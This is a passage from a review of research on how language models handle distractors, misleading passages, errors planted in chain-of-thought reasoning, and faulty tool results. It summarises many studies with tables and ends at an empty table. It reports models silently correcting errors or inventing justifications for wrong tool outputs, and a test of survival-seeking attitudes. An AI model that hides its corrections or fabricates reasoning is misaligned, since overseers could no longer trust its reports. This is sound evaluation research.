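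Distractors seem to do more harm in longer problems. Yang and colleagues report that the error rate grows roughly in proportion to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors, and that for Grok-3-Beta δ rises from 0.11 in two-step problems to 0.49 in five-step ones. But this formula does not fit the scores above. With δ = 0.49, going from one distractor to fifteen would almost quadruple the error rate, whereas Grok's rose only from 57 to 81 percent. The exponents may refer to one of the other measures, so using them for predictions would be unwise.

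Models trained with many distractors became more accurate, even on kinds of problems they had not trained on. This fits the idea that ignoring distractors is partly a habit that models can learn.

### Fewer mistakes at a higher price

Reasoning models have more opportunity to notice that a number is irrelevant, because they can consider it, reject it and start again. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, compared small reasoning models with small standard ones on school problems in Bangla. They added three kinds of distractors:

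- a quantity of the same kind that belongs to someone or something else;
- another property of an object in the problem, such as its weight when the question is about its price;
- an event that changes nothing, because it was only planned or somebody reversed it.

The altered problems contained 2.7 distractors on average. A native speaker with mathematical training checked that the answers had not changed. The table shows the models' accuracy on the larger of the two collections and the length of their output in tokens (words or pieces of words).

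| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, distractors | Tokens, original | Tokens, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.7% | 13.0% | 336 | 710 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.3% | 48.7% | 518 | 612 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 78.2% | 63.1% | 1,767 | 3,522 |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning | 81.1% | 66.9% | 1,802 | 3,534 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained to write graphs | 78.8% | 66.8% | 237 | 356 |

Across both collections, the reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points, while the worst of the standard models lost 41. But the reasoning models used roughly 3,100 tokens per problem, compared with 600 for the standard models, and distractors nearly doubled the length of their reasoning. A parent that receives long reports full of unneeded detail may therefore use more tokens even when it gets the right answer.

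Quantities that belonged to someone else caused the most errors for every type of model. They resemble the right quantity in everything except who they belong to, much as Moses resembles Noah in the trick question about the ark.

The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method. They trained the model to write out the problem as a graph and mark each quantity as relevant or not. An ordinary program then calculates the answer from the graph. The trained model was nearly as accurate as the larger reasoning model and wrote about a tenth as much. To test whether the marking mattered, Al Nazi and colleagues also trained a version without it. On problems with distractors, this version scored 60.4 percent, compared with 65.4 percent for an otherwise identical version with the marking. On the original problems, the two versions scored almost the same. Having to mark each number as relevant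 or not seems to make the model use fewer irrelevant ones.

In *BanglaMATH*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on 60 Bangla problems, each in versions with up to four distractors. They told the models to give only the answer, without any steps. Accuracy fell by about 20 percent for both models with two distractors, and DeepSeek V3 lost more than Gemini with three or four. The researchers did not repeat the test with written steps, so it is unclear how much of the loss the instruction caused.

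### Questions that need several facts

A school problem contains everything needed to solve it, but a parent often has to combine facts from several documents. Researchers study this with multi-hop questions, in which the answer to one part is needed to look up the next. "In which county is Mark Dismore's birthplace located?" takes two hops, first to find that he was born in Greenfield, Indiana, and then that Greenfield is in Hancock County. Greenfield is a subanswer, even if the same model finds both facts.

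Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) use this question in *CRiT-QA* to show how a model can skip a hop. They gave a model only a paragraph about Greenfield that does not mention Dismore. The model answered "Hancock County", presumably because the question asked for a county and the paragraph named one. When they asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable.

To block such shortcuts, Yun and colleagues replaced the real facts with invented ones and added false trails. A four-hop question has four false trails. Each leaves the correct path at a different hop and leads to a wrong answer of the right type, such as another person or place. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the right answer to 45 percent of questions with two or three hops and 41 percent of those with four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 44 percent on two-hop questions to 31 percent on four-hop questions. Longer questions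 also have more false trails, so these figures don't separate the effect of length from the effect of false trails.

Another comparison separates the effect of the false trails from that of the invented facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.1 percent with the real facts and 50.9 percent with invented ones, which contradicted what it had learned in training. Adding the false trails lowered its score further, to 47.7 percent in one of the paper's tables and 44.3 percent in another. That drop of 3 to 7 points is somewhat smaller than the 8 points it lost to the invented facts.

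### Random text and close relatives

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested distractors on a much wider range of tasks. Their NoisyBench combines eleven existing datasets. Three consist of questions about documents, three of reasoning problems and three of questions about a model's attitudes or biases. The other two require the model to serve customers of a shop or an airline by using software tools. Each of the 2,766 items comes in four conditions:

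- no distractor;
- a random document;
- a random conversation between a user and a chatbot;
- a "hard negative", which is a text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was 77.8 with no distractor, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with a random conversation and 48.0 with a hard negative. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to low scores, so a very low score on one dataset can pull down the average for all eleven. For example, the harmonic mean of 80 and 20 is 32, while their ordinary average is 50. The table compares the harmonic means with ordinary averages calculated from the scores on the separate datasets.

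| Model | Harmonic mean, no distractor | Harmonic mean, hard negative | Ordinary average, no distractor | Ordinary average, hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 48.0 | 80.2 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 72.4 | 47.6 | 75.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 50.2 | 75.4 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 6.3 | 48.5 | 26.8 |

Lee and colleagues report that the harmonic mean of the small model in the last row fell by about 80 percent, mainly because its score on the shop tasks dropped from 10.2 to 0.8. By the ordinary average, the model lost about 45 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38 percent by the harmonic mean and 29 percent by the ordinary average, which is still a large loss.

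The averages also combine very different results across tasks. With a hard negative, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on a set of multi-hop questions and from 74.8 to 25.2 on the shop tasks, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also lost only three points on the AIME. So some strong reasoning models can largely ignore distractors in mathematics far harder than the school problems above. But DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0 to 41.4 on the AIME, even though it lost less than seven points on the multi-hop questions, where Gemini lost 51.

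Lee and colleagues also argue that random, harmless text can make a model misaligned, meaning that it no longer behaves as its developers intended. Their main example is a test of social bias on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5 with hard negatives, but only to 90.0 with a random document. Better support comes from a test of whether models express a wish to survive, where a random conversation lowered Gemini's score from 84.4 to 53.7. Even so, the test does not establish whether the model's attitudes changed or it misunderstood the task.

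### Tools and longer reasoning

Lee and colleagues gave reasoning models a workflow in which they could plan, search for documents and use a calculator. The workflow improved the models' results when there were no distractors, but worsened them in all three conditions with distractors. According to the researchers, the workflow encourages models to treat whatever is in their context as evidence. A mistaken idea from one step then becomes part of the plan for the next, and the model searches for more documents about it. The same thing can happen on a larger scale when agents pass errors to one another.

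Searching in steps can still help. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on multi-hop chemistry questions. In one condition, the models received all the correct passages at once and nothing else. In another, they had to search for passages themselves, up to five times, and write a partial answer after each search. They averaged 69.1 percent when given the correct passages and 80.9 percent when they searched.

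Much of this advantage came from writing out the reasoning. Some models had answered in about ten tokens when given the correct passages. When Astaraki and colleagues told three of the models to reason step by step about those passages, GPT-4o's score rose from 56.3 to 78.1 percent, close to the 82.0 percent it reached by searching. The other two came within about three points of their scores with searching. Searching did no harm overall, probably because nobody had planted distractors among the documents. But the models could still go wrong by fixing on a term close to the right one, such as "benzylic" instead of "phenoxyl". The researchers call this a "distractor latch".

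The effect of longer reasoning is also easy to misread. Lee and colleagues found that as distractors became more similar to the question, models wrote longer chains of thought and gave fewer right answers. Distractor length does not explain this, because longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning. The researchers conclude that more reasoning worsens results when distractors are present.

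But the experiment shows only that long reasoning and wrong answers occur together. A similar distractor makes an item harder, and models tend to write more and make more mistakes on hard items. To test whether the extra reasoning itself lowers accuracy, the researchers would have to vary its length on the same item. The Bangla results suggest the opposite, since the models that reasoned at length lost less accuracy. Both findings could be true, because a reasoning model may resist distractors better than a standard one, while an unusually long chain of thought from that model may be a sign that its answer is more likely to be wrong.

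Lee and colleagues also tried several remedies. A prompting method designed for long collections of documents rarely helped, and training on examples of good answers usually made performance worse. Rewarding the models for right answers during training worked better, and rewarding them also for identifying the useful information worked best. With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B's harmonic mean rose from 24.6 to 31.5 under the first reward and to 33.4 under both. As with the graphs, making the model state what was relevant helped, though the additional gain was small.

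### True, but about something else

Unlike these experiments, *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares a distractor with a false statement that points to the same wrong answer. It uses 959 multiple-choice questions about facts that depend on the time, the place or which of several things with the same name is meant.

California's minimum wage, for example, was $9 an hour on January 1, 2015 and $10 a year later. For a question about 2015, there are three passages:

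- the correct passage gives $9 for 2015;
- the out-of-scope passage gives $10 for 2016, which is true but does not answer the question;
- the false passage gives $10 for 2015.

The last two passages support the same wrong answer, which the researchers call the lure. Each question also has two other wrong options and the option "Insufficient information". The researchers tested six models and scored each only on the questions it had answered correctly without any passage, between 388 and 512 of the 959. So if a model chose the lure, the passage had changed its answer from right to wrong.

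| Passages given | Chose the lure | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope | 29.3% | 56.8% |
| False | 75.4% | 18.0% |
| Out-of-scope and correct | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| False and correct | 21.0% | 77.1% |

Much of the first figure comes from one model, OLMo-2-13B, which chose the lure in 73 percent of cases with the out-of-scope passage. The other five models averaged 21 percent. Some of the correct answers given without a passage were also lucky guesses, and a model that only guessed has no knowledge to weigh against a passage. On a sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues kept only those that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders. The out-of-scope passage then misled the models in about 18 percent of cases and the false one in about 58 percent, which are smaller but still substantial effects.

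The kind of mismatch may matter too. The out-of-scope passage misled models in 8 percent of cases for one set of questions about places, but in 74 percent of cases where it described a different person or thing with the same name. The questions came from different sources, so differences in wording could explain some of the gap.

When models were given both the false and the correct passage, they chose the lure in 3.9 percent of cases if the correct passage came first and in 38.1 percent if the false one did. Search systems usually put their highest-ranked passage first, so a false passage in that position could mislead a model even if the correct one follows. However, the passages came after the question, so the first passage was also the closest to it. Wang and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether coming first or being close to the question gave it more influence.

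The experiment is weak evidence about the best current models. All six models tested were open and modest in size, with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers switched off reasoning in the models that had it, and every model had to answer with a single letter, so none had a chance to work through a conflict or flag one. But each passage was a single claim that explicitly stated its year, place or subject. These details are easier to miss in longer documents, so out-of-scope content could mislead the same models more often in practice.

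### Failing to ignore and failing to doubt

The out-of-scope passage and the false passage test different abilities. To reject the $10 for 2016, a model only has to compare the year in the passage with the year in the question. To reject the $10 for 2015, it needs some other reason to think the passage is wrong. In this experiment it had one, because it had just given the right answer from memory. But a passage may be more recent or more reliable than a model's memory, so trusting the passage is not obviously a mistake. A downstream node that receives a false subanswer often has no relevant memory to check it against.

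This difference also explains why the correct passage helped much more in one case than in the other. The wage can be $9 in 2015 and $10 in 2016, so a model can treat both passages as true and use the one that fits the question. But the wage can't be both $9 and $10 on the same day, so the model has to determine which passage is wrong, just as the parent does when a delivery note for 480 bottles conflicts with a report of 460. The comparison doesn't fully isolate this difference, because the two misleading passages differ both in whether they are true and in whether they fit the question. Wang and colleagues would need a passage that is both false and out of scope to separate the two.

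Ignoring the wrong passage is sometimes harder than comparing two years. On the sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues asked the models separately whether each out-of-scope passage applied to the question, and the models correctly said no in only 62.4 percent of cases. When a model judged the passage correctly, it still chose the lure 20.3 percent of the time, compared with 66.1 percent when it judged that the passage applied. The models judged and answered in separate requests, so they may not have checked the scope while answering. If so, this resembles the earlier finding that models accept false claims inside a task even though they correct the same claims when the claims are presented alone.

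Related content can help a model even when it does not directly answer the question, so ignoring all such content would have a drawback. In an example from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, tended to complete the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football". When a statement that Russian is the main language of Russia came first, the model tended to use words such as "Spanish" instead. *Llama See, Llama Do* also found that unrelated or random text made the right answer slightly less likely in all but one of the Llama models tested.

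The same trade-off appears when the prompt includes an instruction to be careful. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with an instruction to answer only from passages that apply to the question, without correcting them from memory, and to abstain if no passage applies or the passages conflict. The table shows how often the models gave the required response. When the prompt contains only the false passage, the required response is the lure, because the passage applies to the question and the model must not correct it.

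| Passages given | Required response | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope | Abstain | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| False | Choose the lure | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| Correct | Answer correctly | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Out-of-scope and correct | Answer correctly | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| False and correct | Abstain | 1.7% | 44.5% |

With only the out-of-scope passage, the instruction roughly halved the share of lures, from 29.3 to 15.1 percent, but it also cut right answers from 56.8 to 7.0 percent. The models were doing what the instruction asked, and the trade may be worthwhile if a wrong answer would be very harmful. The losses with the correct passage are harder to defend. They are equivalent to false alarms, because the models should have used the passage. Even with the instruction, the models failed to abstain in more than half of the cases where one passage contradicted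 the other, so it did not make them reliable at noticing conflicts.

In delegated work, one node's failure to ignore irrelevant information can lead the next node to accept a wrong answer. Suppose a child node is asked how many bottles the crates hold today, but looks up the wrong date and finds last month's count of 360. If it reports "360 bottles on November 1", the parent node can see that the date is wrong. If it reports only "360", a true statement about last month becomes a false one about today, and the parent no longer has the date that would have exposed the mistake.

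## Mistakes inserted into a chain of thought

A model that reads a false passage can check it against its own reasoning, but this is harder if the mistake is already in that reasoning. Researchers can insert a mistake by prefilling the model's chain of thought with a wrong intermediate answer, so that the answer looks like the model's own.

### From 24 percent to 20 percent

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The test has four steps:

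1. The model reasons about a question, usually in three to six sentences, and chooses an answer.
2. A second model rewrites one of those sentences so that it contains a mistake.
3. The researchers delete everything after that sentence, and the first model writes the rest again.
4. The first model chooses an answer, and the researchers compare it with the original one.

In one question, 30 percent of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. Originally, it multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2 percent. When the inserted mistake changed 24 percent to 20 percent, the model continued from the wrong figure and calculated 6 percent. That was not an option, and it chose 4.67 percent.

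According to Lanham and colleagues, the model often chose the nearest option in such cases. Here, 7.2 is slightly closer to 6 than 4.67 is. If the model had chosen the nearest option, it would have carried the mistake forward and still given the right answer, and the test would have recorded no effect.

For each task, the researchers plotted the share of answers that stayed the same against the position of the mistake. They then measured the area over the curve, which is the area between this line and the 100 percent mark, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is roughly the average share of answers that a mistake changes. For example, if mistakes at the start of the reasoning change 40 percent of answers, and this share falls steadily to zero for mistakes at the end, the area is 0.2.

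| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
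| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Lanham and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer or only accompanies an answer it would have given anyway. They inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see if the answer changed. A changed answer was the better result for their purposes, because reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check on the model if the reasoning has no effect. But it also usually means that the model accepted the mistake, which is a bad sign for anyone worried about inherited errors.

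If the answer doesn't change, the model may have corrected the mistake, or it may not have needed the sentence at all. It probably didn't need the sentence on ARC Easy, where it got 96 percent of the questions right without any reasoning. The second model also produced a plausible mistake "at least 80%" of the time, so some of the inserted sentences may not have contained one.

Some answers may have changed by chance, since the model's output was partly random and its answers on AQuA were often wrong anyway. But chance is unlikely to explain the ranking of the tasks, which was almost identical in a simpler test that only cut the reasoning short.

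The researchers also found that on seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model relied on its reasoning more than the 175-billion-parameter one. They compared the models by the share of questions each answered the same way with and without reasoning, which *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) expresses as a formula. The comparison involved no planted mistakes, and a model that got everything right both ways would appear to ignore its reasoning completely. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether larger models notice more errors.

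### The same test with subanswers

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* applies the test to questions that the model splits into subquestions, which is closer to delegated work. Inserted mistakes changed 9.6 percent of final answers when the model used an ordinary chain of thought, 28.7 percent when it answered all the subquestions in one context, and 33.6 percent when it answered each subquestion in a fresh context.

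The researchers regard this as an improvement because the model relied more on what it had written. But a wrong subanswer was also about three times as likely to change the final answer as a mistake in ordinary reasoning. Without inserted mistakes, accuracy was almost the same for ordinary reasoning (86.0 percent) and for subquestions in one context (85.6 percent), so a difference in ability does not explain the gap between those two. One likely reason is that a subanswer has a clear role in the final answer, whereas a model can often do without a given sentence of ordinary reasoning. The experiment used only one model, from 2023.

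### Open and silent recovery

Lanham's test cannot distinguish a model that corrects a mistake from one whose answer never depended on the sentence containing it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* comes closer to separating the two, because its planted errors always change the answer if the model carries them forward. The researchers took correct solutions to school arithmetic problems, altered one number, deleted everything after it and had the model that wrote the solution continue from there. Annotators then read the responses that still reached the right answer.

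They called a recovery faithful if the text showed where the right value came from. The model could write that it had made an error, redo the sum, or give the right value straight after the wrong one. A parent who wrote out 40 times 12 again without mentioning the 460 would therefore count as faithful. In an unfaithful recovery, the right result appears later with no explanation. The table lists the two kinds as open and silent, each as a share of all responses on GSM8K, a widely used collection of school arithmetic problems.

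| Error and context | GPT-4, open | GPT-4, silent | Claude 3 Opus, open | Claude 3 Opus, silent | Llama 3 70B, open | Llama 3 70B, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number too high by 1 | 50.7% | 28.4% | 2.7% | 65.0% | 2.6% | 29.2% |
| Number too high by 101 | 81.1% | 16.7% | 1.8% | 87.9% | 7.0% | 72.3% |
| Number off by 1 to 3 | 51.8% | 26.8% | 3.2% | 66.4% | 1.1% | 41.1% |
| Off by 1 to 3, after garbled text | 69.2% | 14.3% | 1.4% | 97.3% | 0.8% | 51.5% |
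| Off by 1 to 3, with a warning | 65.2% | 14.7% | 15.9% | 60.9% | 4.2% | 38.4% |

All three models recovered more often from large errors than from small ones. The students with the faulty calculator showed the same pattern when the everyday wording made the error look absurd. When GPT-4 recovered, it mostly acknowledged the error, while the other two models reached the right answer without mentioning it.

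The researchers garbled the text by replacing ten non-digit characters before the error. This didn't change the arithmetic, but Claude 3 Opus then recovered from nearly every error, almost always silently. The warning, which told the models to be careful to notice and fix any mistakes, hardly changed how often GPT-4 and Llama 3 recovered, but it made more of their recoveries open. (On two of the other three collections of problems, it also slightly increased GPT-4's silent recoveries.) So a condition that helps a model reach the right answer may not make it more likely to show that something was wrong.

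In another experiment, the researchers varied how much evidence GPT-4 had for the right number:

- If the altered number had already appeared correctly in the question or the reasoning, GPT-4 recovered in 95 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the collection.
- If the number was the result of a new calculation, it recovered in 74 to 79 percent.
- If the researchers altered both the result and its next appearance, it recovered in only 26 to 54 percent.

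In the warehouse example, these errors would be a wrong number of crates, the 460 itself, and a 460 that the model has already reused. Open recoveries fell the most, from 58–73 percent in the first case to 13–25 percent in the last. Models seem to treat a repeated error as more reliable, which is worrying because natural errors often affect later figures. However, the planted errors may not represent natural ones well. When the researchers examined 74 of GPT-4's own failed solutions, they found only 7 with a calculation error of this type that the model then carried forward.

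A model may have information about an error even when it doesn't mention one. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether its reasoning was right. The probe scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the models rated their confidence in wrong reasoning at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 they gave to right reasoning. The probe already scored 0.79 after the first step, so it may partly detect that a question is hard.

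### Harder questions

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested whether models accept more mistakes on harder questions. It used only questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of the model's reasoning, deleted the rest and made the model continue. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, then answered wrongly 3.9 percent of the time on GSM8K, 22.3 percent on MMLU and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers more often on all three, but a small model trained for long reasoning accepted far fewer mistakes.

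The type of mistake does not explain the difference, although the mistakes in GSM8K were altered numbers and the others were false statements. When Jia and Mu used false statements on GSM8K, the rate was still only 6.5 percent, and when they altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems, it was 64.5 percent. The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high because the automatic scoring marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample from that set, two human annotators put the rate at 24 percent, compared with 44 percent from the automatic labels. The annotators' figure is still higher than the 15 percent they found for MMLU and the zero for GSM8K.

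Early mistakes led to wrong answers more often than late ones, partly because a late mistake has fewer steps left to affect. Mistakes inserted a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to a wrong answer in 33.5 percent of cases, compared with 22.5 percent for mistakes inserted three quarters of the way through.

Jia and Mu also had a language model classify whether each right answer came from an explicit correction or from ignoring the mistake. Across four versions of the model's instructions, the share of right answers it attributed to ignoring the mistake ranged from 4 to 89 percent for the same responses. The two human annotators agreed on 97 percent of cases, so the distinction is real, but figures for silent recovery that rely on an automatic judge need human checking.

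### Five kinds of corruption

An upstream node can also return a solution that is incomplete, or correct but confusing. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models clean and corrupted versions of partial solutions to GSM8K problems and asked the models to complete them. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, calculated from the paper's results for individual models.

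| Corruption | Four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) | Four large open models (109 to 685 billion) | Five closed models (size undisclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in an equation | 44.5 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Result in a different unit | 14.3 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | 8.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Missing steps | 7.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

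Model size mattered most when the inserted mistake was a wrong result. Ministral 3B lost 58 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost none. Aravindan and Kejriwal estimate that a model ten times as large loses about 17 points less from wrong results and 3 to 4 points less from the next three kinds of corruption. Irrelevant remarks did almost no damage, and model size had almost no effect on it. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the closed models. They assigned a trillion parameters to GPT-4o-mini, which lost 25 points from wrong results.

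The models also handled wrong results in different ways. One partial solution gave the sum of 42 and 14 buttons as 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and gave the wrong answer. Another partial solution gave 40 minus 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called the 89 a typo and corrected it, while Mistral Large first wrote that it would review the solution, then used the right figure without mentioning the error.

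The results for units are harder to interpret. Aravindan and Kejriwal write that even the largest models lost 20 to 30 percent, but in their results for individual models, only Ministral 3B and GPT-4o-mini lost 20 points or more. The unit conversions were also correct. In one example, the partial solution gives three hours as 10,800 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly described this as incorrectly stated, went back to 180 minutes and still got the right answer. The researchers count this as correcting an error.

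These losses are hard to compare with other experiments. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points here when given wrong results, but in Jia and Mu's experiment, altered numbers led it to a wrong answer in only about 12 percent of cases.

### The final answer line

Solutions in GSM8K normally end with a line such as "The answer is 24". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) argues that many experiments with corrupted reasoning mainly measure what happens to this line.

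Garcia gave models a question together with a finished solution and asked for the answer. When he corrupted the last third of the solution, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell from 97 to 21 percent. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. The last third also contains the answer line, so the drop does not by itself show that the last steps of the reasoning matter most.

To separate the two, Garcia made a second version of each solution that kept the question and reasoning but replaced the answer line with a filler sentence. Corrupting the last third now lowered the model's accuracy by only 4 points, from 96 to 92 percent, instead of 76. The model did need the solution, because it answered only 6 percent of the questions correctly without one. One version of the filler, however, led a larger model, Qwen 2.5-7B, to put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers.

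Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows how often the models gave the right answer.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Corrupting the reasoning made little difference when the answer line was right, which is the result Garcia emphasises. The reasoning mattered much more when the answer line was wrong. Correct reasoning then raised the smaller model's accuracy from 2 to 40 percent, so it did not always copy the last line. The third row is like a child that reports "40 times 12 is 480, so the answer is 460". The parent could notice the contradiction from that report alone, but these small models usually repeated the wrong total.

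Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer in 59 percent of cases when it came at the end of the solution, but in only 2 percent when it came before the question.

Larger models followed the wrong line less often. On the same 100 problems, Qwen 2.5 followed it 6 percent of the time with 14 billion parameters and 1 percent with 32 billion. Phi-4 and Qwen3, also with 14 billion, followed it 30 percent and 48 percent of the time. With no answer line, the 32-billion model lost at most 2 points wherever Garcia corrupted the solution. He concludes that the confound has disappeared at this size. The wrong-line test supports this, but his main results don't include a corruption test of that model with the answer line in place, so they offer no equivalent of the 19-fold comparison. He tested no larger model.

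Garcia proposes three controls for such experiments:

- test whether the model does significantly better with the solution than with the question alone;
- record where the solution states its final answer;
- corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.

If solutions have an answer line, he also recommends repeating the test without it.

### Which results survive

Garcia presents one of his tests as a replication of Lanham's method, but he corrupted finished solutions, including their answer lines. In Lanham's test, the model rewrote everything after the mistake, so any change in its answer resulted from the mistake and not from a second change by the researchers. Lanham's figures therefore still show roughly how often a mistake changed the answer.

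In the first control, reasoning did not improve accuracy on ARC Easy, so the unchanged answers there are not evidence that the model corrected the mistakes. Reasoning hardly helped on LogiQA either, but mistakes changed many answers on that task, so reasoning can evidently mislead a model even when it does little to improve accuracy.

Most of the other results in which models had to continue from a wrong number also hold up, because the researchers deleted everything after the error, including any answer line. These include the findings on open and silent recovery, on harder questions, and on wrong results in *Fragile Thoughts*. Claims that the last steps of a solution matter most are much less secure if those steps also state the answer.

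The small accuracy losses from irrelevant remarks and false equations in *Fragile Thoughts* are also weak evidence of careful reading, because some of the partial solutions already contained the final answer. One solution correctly showed that Roger had 14 − 12 = 2 more pieces of candy than Sandra, then added that the problem's author thought the result was 4. Ministral 3B only had to repeat the 2, but it answered 4, the last number in the text.

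## Whether it matters who made the error

A mistake inserted into a chain of thought looks like the model's own work, while a wrong tool result or a user's wrong equation comes from elsewhere. Models might treat the same mistake differently depending on its apparent source. An early reason to think so came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), in which Zhang, Press and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is prime. GPT-4 wrongly answered no, and justified this by writing that 13 × 745 = 9,677. Asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly answered no. The researchers called this "hallucination snowballing", because one false statement (a hallucination) leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

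Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", so they committed to an answer before working anything out. ChatGPT was right 40 percent of the time and GPT-4 only 17 percent. These scores are below chance because all the questions on a topic had the same answer, so a model that favoured the wrong word could fail nearly all of them. The researchers then asked the models, in new conversations, about the false claims they had used as justification. ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of these claims as false, and GPT-4 87 percent.

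Telling the models to think step by step removed most wrong answers. But when GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95 percent of the time.

The experiment does not show that models judge their own errors more leniently. All the claims were false, so a model that tended to answer no would appear to recognise the errors. The new conversation also left out the wrong answer that the claim had supported, and it used a simpler question. To measure the effect of the source alone, researchers have to present the same error twice and change only where it comes from.

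### A broken calculator

The first tests of wrong tool results did not make that comparison, but they showed how readily models accept an outside error. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models a broken calculator, much as LaCour and colleagues had done with students. The models had to solve 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), and each prompt included a calculator result with one of three errors:

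- a wrong digit, such as 21 instead of 25;
- an extra or missing digit, such as 205 instead of 25;
- the wrong sign, such as −25 instead of 25.

The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy fell by up to 47 percent compared with their best results without a calculator. Sun and colleagues then used a short disclaimer to warn the models that the tool can be wrong and ask them to verify its output. The table shows accuracy with the broken calculator when the models reasoned step by step.

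| Model | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% |

The disclaimer helped most when a model could do the arithmetic but had not been doing it. Worked examples had a similar effect on GPT-3.5, which reached 87 percent accuracy with five examples and no disclaimer. But they lowered Command-R's accuracy from 29 to 11 percent.

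In a second task, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's result, which was right half the time. GPT-4 judged between 91 and 97 percent of results correctly, depending on the prompt. The smaller models accepted too many wrong results when they weren't warned and rejected too many right ones when they were, so some of their apparent improvement at detecting errors came from rejecting more results overall.

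Models were more likely to reject a wrong result when more of its characters had changed, and the size of the error mattered less. If the right answer is 123, for example, 119 is off by only 4 but has two wrong digits. Wrong signs, however, were the easiest errors for GPT-4 and Gemini to spot, even though they change only one character. All the models missed many more errors when the right answer was above a million. They also noticed more errors in problems they could solve themselves, although the larger models still noticed most errors in problems they could not solve.

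### Wrong tool results in 2026

Sun's models are now old, and they never used the calculator themselves, since the prompt already contained its result. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 newer models call tools themselves and altered the results the tools returned. They measured how often a model's final answer contained the planted error. They also calculated this rate for only the items the model usually got right without the tool.

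| Tool and task | Planted error | Accepted, all items | Accepted, items the model could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
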